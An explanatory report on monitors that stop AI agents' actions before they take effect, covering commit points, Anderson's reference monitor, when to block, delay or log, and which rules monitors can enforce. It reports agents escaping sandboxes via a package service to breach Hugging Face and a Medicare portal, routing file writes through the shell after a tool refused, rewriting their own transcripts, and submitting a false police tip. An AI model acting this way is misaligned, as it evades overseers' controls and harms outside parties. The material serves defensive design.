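# Stopping an AI agent's action in hardware before it takes effect

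## How an agent's action travels from the model to the world

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model's output text includes tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this payment". The software carries out each request and returns the result to the model, which then writes the next request. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and handle payments. The access agents need for this work also lets them do damage. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) cites reports of agents that deleted production databases or tried to wipe a user's whole system.

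Operators can record an agent's actions and review them later, or check each action and stop the bad ones before they take effect. Most checks that stop actions today are software. A hardware version would put the check into the processor, or into a chip beside it, where neither the agent nor a program it has written could switch it off. How well that could work depends on the route an action takes through the machine and the point on that route after which it can no longer be stopped.

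### One transfer, step by step

Suppose a small firm tells its agent to pay a supplier's invoice for 900 dollars. The agent has a payment tool like the one in AgentDojo, a common test of agent security. *ToolSafe* (2026) lists that tool in full; it takes a recipient's account number, an amount, a subject and a date. Commercial payment agents work similarly. *Banking Done Right* (2025) describes one that a digital bank runs for its customers. It extracts the payee, bank, account, amount and purpose from a message or a photographed bill, checks them against local banking rules, and executes the transfer in the bank's own systems. The relevant difference is that the firm's agent runs on the firm's machine and reaches the bank over a network.

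*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs. The agent software, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the instructions, the list of available tools and the conversation so far, and sends it to the model. The model either writes a final reply or requests a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness executes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single user instruction can lead to hundreds of tool calls before the final reply.

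An accelerator, usually a GPU, runs the agent's model, and the CPU does almost everything else. *Towards a Trustworthy and Governable Internet of Agentics* (2026) assigns the CPU the work of parsing, building prompts, running tools and making any policy checks. An agent alternates between the two chips many times in one task, according to *CPU Micro-Architectural Characteristic Sensitivity Study on CPU-Side Agentic Task Latency* (Adiletta, Ji and colleagues, 2026). *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (Raj, Kundu and colleagues, 2025) measured five agent workloads and found that tools on the CPU took up to 88% of the total time in the tool-heavy ones.

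The transfer begins on the accelerator as a string of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. According to *Exstill* (2026), a small model on a GPU serving a single conversation needs about two milliseconds per token, so a tool call of fifty tokens takes about a tenth of a second. The reasoning before the call usually takes longer. The same paper examined eight customer-service episodes, in which reasoning made up 86% of the tokens. No money has moved at this stage, because the harness cannot start the payment tool until the model has finished writing the arguments.

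The harness, which runs on a CPU, then turns the tokens into a tool name and arguments. This CPU is often in a different building from the accelerator. For example, Codex's command-line version runs on the user's computer and by default queries a model on OpenAI's servers. In that setup, the model's provider would own a monitor inside the accelerator, and the user would own one inside the CPU.

Next, the payment tool runs as an ordinary process on the CPU. To reach the network, it has to make system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel to open a connection and send data. The kernel places the data in memory, the network card reads it from there and sends it out as packets, and the bank's server checks the request and books the transfer.

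| Step | Chip | Form of the transfer | Can the firm's side still stop it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model writes the tool call | Accelerator | Tokens | Yes |
| The harness parses the call | CPU | Tool name, payee, amount | Yes |
| The payment tool makes system calls | CPU | Bytes, usually encrypted | Yes |
| The network card sends the request | Network card or DPU | Packets | Until the request has left: the commit point |
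| The bank accepts and books the transfer | The bank's processors | Ledger entry | No |

### Where the commit point lies

The commit point is the last step at which anyone can stop an action before it has any outside effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) places it at the moment after which the tool can no longer revoke the action on its own, such as when it sends the request that captures a payment. For the 900-dollar payment, that moment comes when the last packet of the request leaves the network card. A bank's server normally cannot act on an incomplete request, so a monitor can still stop the payment by withholding the last packet.

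The law allows a short time after that to cancel the payment, but the firm does not control whether the cancellation succeeds. Under New York's commercial code (New York State Senate, *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order*, 2025), a cancellation takes effect if it reaches the bank early enough for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. After acceptance, the bank has to agree or a rule of the payment system has to allow it. Once the payee's bank has also accepted, the order can be cancelled only if it was unauthorised or involved one of a few kinds of mistake, such as a duplicate or an excessive amount, and the sender generally owes the bank its expenses for the attempt. Instant payments leave almost no time to cancel. The Federal Reserve's *Frequently Asked Questions* about FedNow, written before the service launched in 2023, describes payments that settle within seconds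 at any hour and a requirement that banks give the payee the money immediately.

The commit point of a local file deletion is a system call, which may be the whole action, and nothing reaches the network card. Joos and Pradel give an example from their tests of coding agents. An attacker supplied a tool that validated a software patch, as advertised, but also deleted a system file that holds group passwords. An existing defence that watched events as they occurred correctly flagged the deletion and killed the process, but the file was already gone.

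A motor command takes effect later and in stages. An agent that runs a warehouse robot typically issues a goal, such as moving a pallet, and a controller translates the goal into a rapid stream of small position or speed commands. Each of these takes effect when the drive electronics put current through the motor. A monitor can refuse the goal or cut off the stream, but stopping partway does not undo the movement so far, and stopping with a raised load may create a new danger.

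Designers can also move the commit point. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) runs an agent inside a small virtual machine and applies its file changes to a copy that only the agent can read. The real files change only when the monitor releases the copy, so a deletion inside the virtual machine can be undone until then. The monitor also holds requests that would change something on a remote server, and gives the agent a stand-in answer so that it can continue. A stand-in does not work for a request to fetch a web page, because the agent needs the actual contents, so the monitor has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Fetching a page can also do harm, because an agent can leak a private key by writing it into the page's address.

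### Actions without a declared tool call

So far, software could read the transfer's name, payee and amount before anything happened. An agent that can run code does not need to provide them. Codex gives its model a general tool for shell commands, which can start any program the system permits. The agent could write a short script that contacts the bank directly, then use the shell to run it. The declared tool call would contain the command to run the script but not the 900 dollar amount.

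Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, asked Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, to write a file outside its permitted folder, with approval prompts turned off. The agent's file tool refuses such writes, but in all five runs the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that the check applied only to the file tool and did not prevent the same write through the shell.

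A mechanism for stopping an agent's actions has to cover the code the agent runs as well as the tool calls it declares. Hempel and colleagues place their monitor at the edge of the virtual machine because tool calls, shell commands and scripts the agent writes all cross that edge as the same file and network operations. They want complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through the monitor before it can take effect.

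### Blocking, logging and switching off

People often use "monitoring" for three mechanisms that do different things to the 900 dollars.

An action cannot pass its commit point until a blocking monitor approves it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The monitor intercepts the tool call, works out what state the call would produce, and checks that state against a policy. It then either lets the call run or discards it and returns an explanation to the agent. For example, it would block a payment to anyone who is not on the firm's list of suppliers.

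An audit log records actions for someone to review after they have taken effect. It can show who paid whom and why, and help the firm recover the money or correct its rules, but it can't stop the transfer. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, makes this criticism of the systems that many companies use to collect security events, and proposes that a blocking monitor also write a tamper-evident record of each decision. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts when their approval prompts were off, which makes a transcript poor evidence against the agent that wrote it.

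A kill switch stops the whole agent or its computing power. It suits an agent that has gone wrong in general, but is a poor way to stop a single payment because actions already under way may finish without the agent. Khan tested six widely used agent frameworks and found cases in which a tool call took effect after the operator had seen the run reported as cancelled or timed out. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success in all five runs while the process kept running. Likewise, if someone cuts power to the accelerator just after the model has written the payment call, the model produces no more tokens, but the CPU already has everything it needs to send the money.

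A mechanism that looks like a blocking monitor may still let actions through. Five of Khan's six frameworks can pause for human approval before an action, but in all five the pause stopped only that action's branch of the work, so another action requested in the same step went ahead while the human was still deciding. The fault did not appear in ordinary customer-service tasks, because the models made their changes one at a time, but an attacker could trigger it reliably by planting instructions.

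### Anderson's reference monitor

The standard for judging a blocking monitor is more than fifty years old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, wrote for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer and had to assume that some of them would write hostile programs. Anderson's panel proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. It has to meet three requirements:

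- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is always invoked.
- It is small enough that analysis and tests can cover it completely.

Anderson showed how a real machine failed these requirements. The Honeywell 635 had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, which worked on the user's behalf with that confinement mostly suspended, so the check was not always invoked. The operating system did not qualify as the monitor either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

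Li and colleagues apply the same criteria to agents. Rules written into the prompt meet none of them, since the model may ignore the rules and hostile text can override them. A check outside the model can do better. *Causality Laundering* (2026), for example, claims all three properties for a software proxy that runs in a separate process as the only path between the model and its tools. The claim is reasonable if the agent can only call those tools. If the agent also has a shell on the same machine, a lower layer of the system has to ensure that the proxy is still the only path.

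Anderson similarly said that a software monitor might be adequate for a system that only answers queries, but that a system on which users could write arbitrary programs would need hardware to make the checks fast enough. An agent with a fixed payment tool resembles the query system, and an agent with a shell resembles the programmable one.

Speed is now only part of the case for hardware. Joos and Pradel's monitor, which checks system calls, relies on the operating system's kernel, so an attacker who takes over the kernel can also disable the monitor. A check on a separate chip could survive that attack. It could also be harder to avoid, because every packet to the bank leaves through the network card, whichever program produced it. It is less certain that the check would be smaller, since some of these chips run their own full operating system. Hardware also doesn't help judge whether a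 payment is correct, because a chip can't work out from packets whether the firm owes this supplier 900 dollars.

### The hardware parts

Ordinary programs need system calls because the CPU runs them in a restricted mode that denies them direct access to devices and to each other's memory. The kernel runs in a privileged mode with few such limits. Virtual machines add another layer beneath the kernel. Hempel and colleagues rely on the hardware support for this layer, though their monitor is software running on the host.

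The accelerator has its own memory and receives its work from driver software on the CPU. Usually, it holds the model and the conversation but has no access to the firm's files or bank connection, and it outputs numbers that other software turns into text.

A data processing unit, or DPU, is a network card with its own processor and memory, separate from the host's. It can inspect, delay or drop packets even when an attacker controls the host's operating system, as long as the host cannot reconfigure the DPU. The 900-dollar request would pass through the DPU, but a command to delete a file on the host's own disk would not.

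Network cards, accelerators and disks can read and write main memory without going through the CPU. A hardware unit called the IOMMU limits which memory each device can access. Without it, a misdirected or hostile device could overwrite monitoring software in memory. The IOMMU checks only memory addresses, not what the data means. It follows tables written by the operating system or the virtual-machine software, so its protection depends on that software.

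A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor whose memory the operating system cannot read or change. A monitor inside one would be hard to tamper with, but the operating system can bypass it, for example by sending a payment by another route. One remedy is to keep the key that signs payment requests inside the environment and have the bank reject any unsigned request.

The bank would then want to know what software holds the key. It can check this through remote attestation, in which the chip computes a digital fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The bank compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A match identifies the monitor's code, but it does not show that the code is free of errors or that the firm's other routes to its money pass through the monitor.

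## Deciding which actions to block and which only to log

A hardware monitor is worth building only for actions that someone wants to stop. Checking an action before it happens takes time and computing power, and every monitor will sometimes stop a harmless action. For many actions, it is more practical to let them happen, keep an audit log and repair any damage afterwards. The designer therefore has to decide which actions the monitor should hold up before deciding where to put it.

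### The case for blocking

Some harm is permanent. If the firm's agent sends the 900 dollars to a fraudster over an instant-payment network, the fraudster can move the money before anyone at the firm opens the log. Leaked data is even harder to recover. A firm can replace a leaked password, but it can't take back a list of customers' addresses that a stranger has copied.

Blocking also works when nobody is watching. A log prevents further harm only if someone reads it, understands it and acts on it, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls on one instruction can finish the damage long before that. The explanation a blocking monitor returns may help the agent find a legitimate way to do the task.

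### The case for logging

Logging adds almost no delay because the action takes effect without waiting for review. False alarms also do little harm when an action is only logged. A reviewer who wrongly suspects a payment loses a few minutes, whereas a monitor that wrongly blocks it may leave a supplier unpaid.

The reviewer also has more evidence than a blocking monitor. Ten payments of 900 dollars to a new supplier may each look ordinary, but together suggest that someone is splitting a large payment to stay under an approval limit. A blocking monitor can keep running totals, but only for patterns its designer thought of. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's staff had to connect thousands of weak signals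 from several systems, because thousands of failed attempts hid the path that worked. They used AI tools to reconstruct 17,600 actions. Many of those events, on their own, would have given a monitor little reason to block.

Logging also lets reviewers judge actions more slowly, better and more than once. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three cases. It had missed some relevant transcripts, and in August staff found a fourth case among them. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This wider search found no other case as serious. A blocking monitor can check each action only once,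 but Anthropic could search the logs again after its first search missed a case. However, the fourth case dated from January, so it had gone unnoticed in the logs for about seven months.

### What a check is worth

A simple formula helps to weigh these arguments. Let p be the chance that an action is harmful, L the loss it would cause, and r the share of that loss that later detection recovers. With only a log, the expected loss per action is p·(1−r)·L. A blocking monitor that catches a share m of harmful actions removes that share of the expected loss. If c is the cost of the check per action, including delays and false blocks, blocking pays when

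p · m · (1 − r) · L > c

Suppose that one payment in 100,000 is harmful (p = 0.00001), that a harmful payment costs 50,000 dollars, and that the monitor catches 90% of them. If later detection recovers 20% of the loss, the check is worth 0.00001 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 50,000 = 0.36 dollars per payment, far more than a check that costs one cent. If later detection recovers 99%, perhaps because the money went to a regular supplier who will return it, the same check is worth less than half a cent, and the firm would do better to rely on the log.

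A firm is unlikely to know p or L very precisely, but r is easier to judge because the firm usually knows whether it can reverse an action. In this example, r alone changed the value of the check eightyfold. Reversibility is therefore a sensible place to start when sorting actions.

A catch rate of 90% may be too high for an agent that is trying to evade the monitor. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught eight every time, which puts the catch rate m between 0.2 and 0.5. At those rates, the check that was worth 36 cents is worth between 8 and 20 cents.

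The formula also treats each action as a separate event, but a blocked agent can try again. If a monitor catches 90% of attempts and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through is about 65%. Operators can limit this risk by pausing the agent after a few blocks, which requires logging the actions the monitor blocks.

### The false-block problem

Harmful actions are rare, so even an accurate monitor will block more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose a company's agents perform a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful actions and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones will stop about ten harmful actions and 1,000 harmless ones, so only about one block in a hundred will be correct.

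If a person spends two minutes reviewing each blocked action, the company needs about 33 hours of review a day, or four full-time staff. Reviewers who see a hundred false alarms for every real one are also likely to start approving actions without looking.

Whether 1,000 false blocks a day are too many depends on how much of each loss the company could recover later. If each harmful action causes a 50,000 dollar loss and the company can recover 20% of it, the monitor prevents about 396,000 dollars of losses a day, so it is worth using if a false block costs less than about 400 dollars. If the company can recover 99%, the monitor prevents about 5,000 dollars a day, so a false block must cost less than about 5 dollars.

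The company can also check fewer actions. Suppose only 10,000 of the million actions could do lasting damage, and all ten harmful ones are among them. If the monitor checks only those 10,000, it still stops about ten harmful actions, but false blocks fall from 1,000 to ten. Most of an agent's actions are things like reading files and running searches, so a reduction of this size may be realistic for some companies. This works only if the company sorts the actions correctly, because the monitor won't stop a harmful action in the unchecked group.

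### How late review came in 2026

The value of r depends heavily on how soon someone notices the harm. Three incidents from the summer of 2026 suggest that even the leading AI companies can take weeks or months to notice it.

#### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the company had turned off some of its usual safeguards and ran the agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment without direct internet access. The agents escaped through an internal service that supplied software packages, then broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. The break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face announced it on 16 July. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, nine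 days after the break-in began.

OpenAI had received earlier warnings. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents probing the internal network. Responders traced the activity to the same kind of test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July, the agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed, and OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day.

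OpenAI has since expanded a system in which AI monitors examine agents' reasoning and actions. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet three days before it, but OpenAI made the estimate knowing what the incident looked like. The 30-minute rule addresses the failure of 27 June, because staff who are unsure now have to pause the test.

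A 30-minute delay would have been too long if the alarm had come only when the break-in started. According to OpenAI's timeline, agents first made a Hugging Face server reveal its internal settings at 04:38 on 11 July. By 05:04, 26 minutes later, they had posted production credentials to a message board that other agents were using.

OpenAI already had a blocking rule for this case. On 9 July, its network controls refused an agent's direct attempt to reach the internet, but the agent then went through the package service. OpenAI lacked complete mediation, which means checking every access. A separate check that let the package service contact only a few approved sites would not have required a list of the software flaws the agents exploited, which nobody could have written because the flaws were unknown.

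OpenAI also tried its auto-review feature on records of the incident. This feature has a second model review tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The result is encouraging about m, but these runs were already known to be dangerous, so they are weak evidence about how many harmless actions the reviewer would stop.

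#### The Medicare portal

Another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of training and evaluation runs. It emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, and the agency's staff noticed the email the next day, 84 days after the breach. OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and accepted that it should have responded better.

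The damage seems to have been small. The agent read parts of the server's program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. If it had copied such records, finding out 54 days later would have done almost nothing to recover them.

A precise rule would have been hard to write beforehand. The agent's task was to research medical spending, so it had good reason to visit the portal, and its attack went through the same public interface as ordinary queries. A monitor could search requests for known attack patterns, but an agent that can find new flaws can probably also write a request that matches none of them.

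A broad rule would have let agents in training read stored copies of web pages but not contact live sites. OpenAI now applies a similar rule to its high-risk workloads. Such a rule makes some tasks impossible, and a persistent agent may attack the restriction. In May, an agent without internet access had to complete a spreadsheet that depended on files stored online, and it tried to compromise the package service to reach them. A broad rule therefore needs a monitor that the agent can't get around.

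#### The false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Mae Anderson, 2026) reports that the model's assignment was to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about the case. Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (CBS News, 2026). On 9 October, the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026), which lists the submission of sensitive forms as one of four kinds of unintended action and describes the real-world impact as minimal.

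Here it would have been easy to write a rule that let an agent on a randomly chosen website read pages but blocked it from submitting forms. The rule would also have stopped some harmless forms, such as search boxes, but a failed example task does a test operator almost no harm. Instructing the model not to submit forms is a weaker substitute. Mae Anderson also reports a separate case in which Anthropic's model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

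In all three incidents, a crude rule about what could leave the machine would probably have prevented the harm without a monitor having to judge the agent's intentions. This favours simple monitors at the network boundary, at least for tests and training. The same rules would interfere much more with a deployed agent's work, because an agent that books travel or pays invoices has to submit forms to live websites all day.

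### Why blocking also improves the log

A monitor that has to approve an action is also in a good position to record it, so blocking and logging can be combined. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and supports it with tests of a software firewall called Aegis. Before a tool call runs, Aegis extracts the text from its arguments, scans it for signs of risk and applies the operator's policies. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer.

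The tests covered 14 agent frameworks. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a hand-picked set, which included planted instructions, unauthorised use of tools and data theft. It also wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Over 1,000 calls, the median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of delays were no longer than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are small compared with the one to 30 seconds that a model typically takes to respond.

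These numbers show that checking every declared tool call is practical, but they are weaker evidence that the checks are accurate. Even if the 48 attacks had been a random sample, blocking all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 6%, and real attackers can adapt to the rules. The false-block rate is based on only six calls out of 500. If the same rate held at the company with a million actions a day, Aegis would stop about 12,000 harmless actions to catch ten harmful ones. The harmless calls were mostly simple ones, such as database queries and file reads, and a company could choose not to check many of these.

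For each call, Aegis records the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision. It signs each record and links it to the previous one, so later changes are detectable. Storing the records on a separate chip, such as a DPU, would also put them out of the agent's reach.

Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is blocked by a policy check, then rewrites the email and gets a human to approve the new version. If the log contains only the email that went out, and not the decisions to block and approve, an auditor can't tell whether the agent did its job normally or found a way around the policy. They also prove that if a rule depends on information the log never recorded, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, if a firm requires a manager to approve payments over 500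 dollars and the log has no field for approvals, a reviewer can't tell from the log whether a 900-dollar payment was allowed.

The argument holds only for actions that pass through the monitor. A firewall for tool calls may miss a payment that the agent makes through a script. Aegis's records are also more reliable for identifying which agent made a call than who originally requested it, which matters when agents delegate work to one another. But a company that buys a blocking monitor also gets much of a good audit log, and some products already offer both blocking and logging. Nvidia's OpenShell, for example, traces agents' actions and enforces security policies outside the model (Wheatley, 2026, *Nvidia debuts enhanced safety controls to rein in rogue AI agents*).

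### Block, delay or log

A middle option between blocking and logging is to hold the action while a person or a slower model reviews it. Delay suits actions that are hard to reverse, need judgement and can wait. It gives the reviewer some of the time that makes log review accurate, before the harm has happened. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, by contrast, the agent can continue to act while staff investigate.

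An outright block is best when the harm is hard to reverse and a short rule can settle the question. Logging alone is enough when the firm can undo the action cheaply or when little is at stake. The monitor should log the actions it blocks or delays as well. For the small firm and some of the other cases so far, the sorting might look like this:

| Action | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to an account that is not on the supplier list | Block | The money is hard to recover, and the list settles the question |
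| Unusually large payment to a listed supplier | Delay | Someone has to compare it with the invoice, and the supplier can wait |
| Ordinary payment to a listed supplier | Log | The supplier will usually refund a mistake |
| Sending data to an unapproved destination | Block | Nobody can recall leaked data |
| Deleting a database | Delay | The deletion is rarely urgent, and a person can confirm it |
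| Editing files that have a saved history | Log | The firm can restore the earlier version |
| Submitting a form on a live website during a test | Block | Few tests need it, and strangers bear the harm |
| Robot command above a speed limit | Block | An injury is permanent, and the check is a comparison of two numbers |
| Changing the monitor's rules or deleting its log | Block | All later checks and reviews depend on them |

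The same action can belong in different rows at different firms. A shop that sells to the public can't list every customer in advance, so it might delay refunds to new accounts, while the small firm would block payments to new accounts. Some new kinds of action will fit none of the rows. Delay is a reasonable default for these. The firm can move an action to "log" once reviewers have seen enough harmless examples, or to "block" once someone has found a rule that identifies the harmful ones.

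## Writing rules that a blocking monitor can enforce

Some instructions turn easily into a test that a monitor can apply to each action, such as "block payments to accounts that are not on the supplier list". Others have no such test, however fast or well protected the monitor is. Suppose that a firm wants its agents to follow four rules:

- No transfer above 1,000 dollars without approval.
- No outside message after reading a customer file.
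- The agent must eventually report.
- Do not deceive the user.

A monitor can enforce the rules on transfers and messages as written, but it can enforce only narrower substitutes for the other two.

### What a monitor can enforce by halting the agent

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) examined monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it if the next step would break a rule. Reference monitors, firewalls and most hardware protection mechanisms work this way. Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties. A rule is a safety property if every run that breaks it does so within a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does later can repair the violation.

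The result follows from the information available to such a monitor. It observes only one run, so whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone, not on what the program might have done otherwise. It can't observe future steps, so if the steps so far break the rule, it has to halt the program even if later steps might have made up for the breach, because the program might stop before taking them. It also has to decide after a finite number of steps, so it can't act on a violation that would take infinitely many steps to establish.

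A transfer of $1,500 without approval breaks the approval rule when it goes out, and a later approval doesn't change that. The monitor can halt the agent just before the transfer. But an agent that has taken a thousand actions without a report could still report on the next one, so at no step has it definitely broken the reporting rule.

### The message rule as a state machine

Schneider wrote enforceable rules as security automata, which are machines that change state as the program takes steps and reject any step for which they have no transition. One of his examples forbids a program to send anything after it has read a file. The rule about customer files needs the same two states:

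```
              reads a customer file
   CLEAN  ----------------------------->  RESTRICTED

   any other action:                      outside message: block
   allow, stay CLEAN                      any other action: allow,

stay RESTRICTED
```

Suppose that an agent takes these five steps:

| Step | Action | State before | Decision | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a product manual | Clean | Allow | Clean |
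| 2 | Emails a supplier | Clean | Allow | Clean |
| 3 | Reads a customer file | Clean | Allow | Restricted |
| 4 | Saves a summary in an internal folder | Restricted | Allow | Restricted |
| 5 | Emails the summary to an outside address | Restricted | Block | Restricted |

The monitor allows the email in step 2 and blocks the one in step 5 only because the state has changed. Schneider's monitor would halt the agent at step 5, but it could instead refuse the step and let the agent continue. He noted that adding this option doesn't change which rules are enforceable.

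This rule has two states, so it takes one bit per agent, or 1,250 bytes for 10,000 agents. Twenty such rules need 25 kilobytes, although together they have about a million possible states per agent. A finer rule might let an agent write only to customers whose files it has read. With 1,000 customers, the monitor would need 1,000 bits per agent to record which files it has read, or 1.25 megabytes in all.

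The firm also has to decide when an agent returns to the clean state. Resetting it at the start of a new task is safe only if the agent keeps no conversation, notes or files from the old one. An agent could pass the customer's details to a second agent that is still in the clean state, so the monitor has to extend the restriction to any agent that receives data from a restricted one. As Schneider warned about his own example, the rule works only if "send" covers every way of sending a message, including obscure ones.

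The firm wants to prevent leaks of customer data, but no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly that. A message leaks the file if it would have been different had the file been different, and the monitor observes only what actually happened. The firm therefore has to forbid more than it wants to. For example, the rule would block an order for printer paper if the agent had looked up a customer beforehand.

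### Holding actions back until the agent reports

A monitor that can hold actions back can enforce more rules than one that can only halt the program. *Edit Automata* (Walker, Bauer and Ligatti, 2003) described monitors that can suppress a program's actions and insert others, as well as halt it. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) extended the idea to programs that may run forever and proved that such monitors can enforce some rules that are not safety properties.

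The monitor makes it appear to the program that its actions have gone through, but stores them and releases them only once the whole sequence obeys the rule. One example in the 2005 paper is the rule that a program must eventually perform an audit if it does anything. The reporting rule has the same form. A monitor could store an agent's file changes and release them when the report arrives, much as Hempel and colleagues' virtual machine keeps changes in a private copy. The monitor can't make the agent report, but none of the agent's changes take effect until it does.

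Holding an action back fails when the agent needs a real response to continue. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the program should not have sent it. Likewise, the monitor can hold a payment only if the agent's next steps don't depend on the bank's answer. Delay can also change an action's effect, as when the price moves before a currency trade goes through. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks a secret key that the action requires.

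The sequence also has to keep reaching points at which it obeys the rule. Ligatti and colleagues show that this can fail for a rule that a program must eventually close everything it opens. If the program always opens a second file before closing the first, at least one file is always open. Similarly, an agent that works on overlapping tasks could always have an unreported task, so the monitor would never release anything. A separate queue for each task would avoid this, but actions from different tasks might then take effect out of order.

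A simpler substitute is to block all further actions after 50 actions without a report. This rule is a safety property and needs only a six-bit counter for each agent.

### Events a monitor can prevent and events it can only observe

A monitor can't enforce every safety property, because there are some events it can only observe, not prevent. For example, it can refuse a login, but it can't stop a clock from ticking. Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2013) drew this distinction in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*. Roughly, they found that a rule is enforceable if only a preventable event can break it and a program can check whether it has been obeyed so far.

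Two of their examples look alike, but a monitor can enforce only the first. It can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" by refusing the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop time from passing. It can't enforce "deliver within three time units of a request", because it can't make the delivery itself or stop time from passing. For the same reason, it can't guarantee that an agent reports within ten minutes, but it can refuse every action once ten minutes have passed without a report.

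Whether a monitor can enforce a rule therefore depends on where it is in the machine. A monitor on the network card can block messages but not reads from the local disk. If another part of the machine reliably reports those reads to it, it can enforce "no sending outside messages after reading a customer file". It can't enforce "no reading customer files after receiving an outside message", because it would have to block the disk read.

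An engineer can check whether a rule is enforceable before building anything. Basin and colleagues give a procedure that takes a rule written as a finite state machine, decides whether a monitor can enforce it and, if so, constructs the monitor. The computation can become impractical for large state machines, but it should be manageable for rules with a few states.

### The rule against deception

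"Do not deceive the user" fails for another reason. The rule could be a safety property in form, since a lie occurs at a definite step, but a monitor also needs a test that a computer can apply to the events it sees. Nobody can write such a test for deception in general, because whether a message deceives depends on what it means, what is true and what the user will conclude from it. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) states that monitors that check the structure of events cannot check rules about the meaning of free text.

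A firm can enforce parts of the rule. If agents confirm payments on a standard receipt, a monitor can block any receipt that doesn't match a completed payment. The agent could still deceive the user in ordinary prose, but not on the receipt. The versions of the four rules that a monitor can enforce need little memory:

| Rule the firm wants | Rule a monitor can enforce | State per agent | For 10,000 agents |
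|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer above 1,000 dollars without approval | Block unless an unused approval matches the payee and amount | 128 bits for one approval | 160 kB |
| No outside message after reading a customer file | The same | 1 bit | 1.25 kB |
| The agent must eventually report | Block after 50 actions without a report | 6 bits | 7.5 kB |
| Do not deceive the user | Block a receipt that doesn't match the last payment | 128 bits for one payment | 160 kB |

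The 128 bits hold a 64-bit fingerprint of the payee's account, 32 bits for the amount and 32 bits for a time.

### How agent rule systems express these rules

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, offer a small language in which each rule names an event, the conditions to check and the response. The approval rule could look like this:

```
rule @large_transfer
trigger Transfer
check amount_above_1000
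enforce user_inspection
end
```

Before any transfer, the system checks the amount and, if it is too high, asks the user to confirm. It could instead stop the agent, run a predefined action or have a language model reconsider the plan. The last option is a weak safeguard because it returns the decision to a model.

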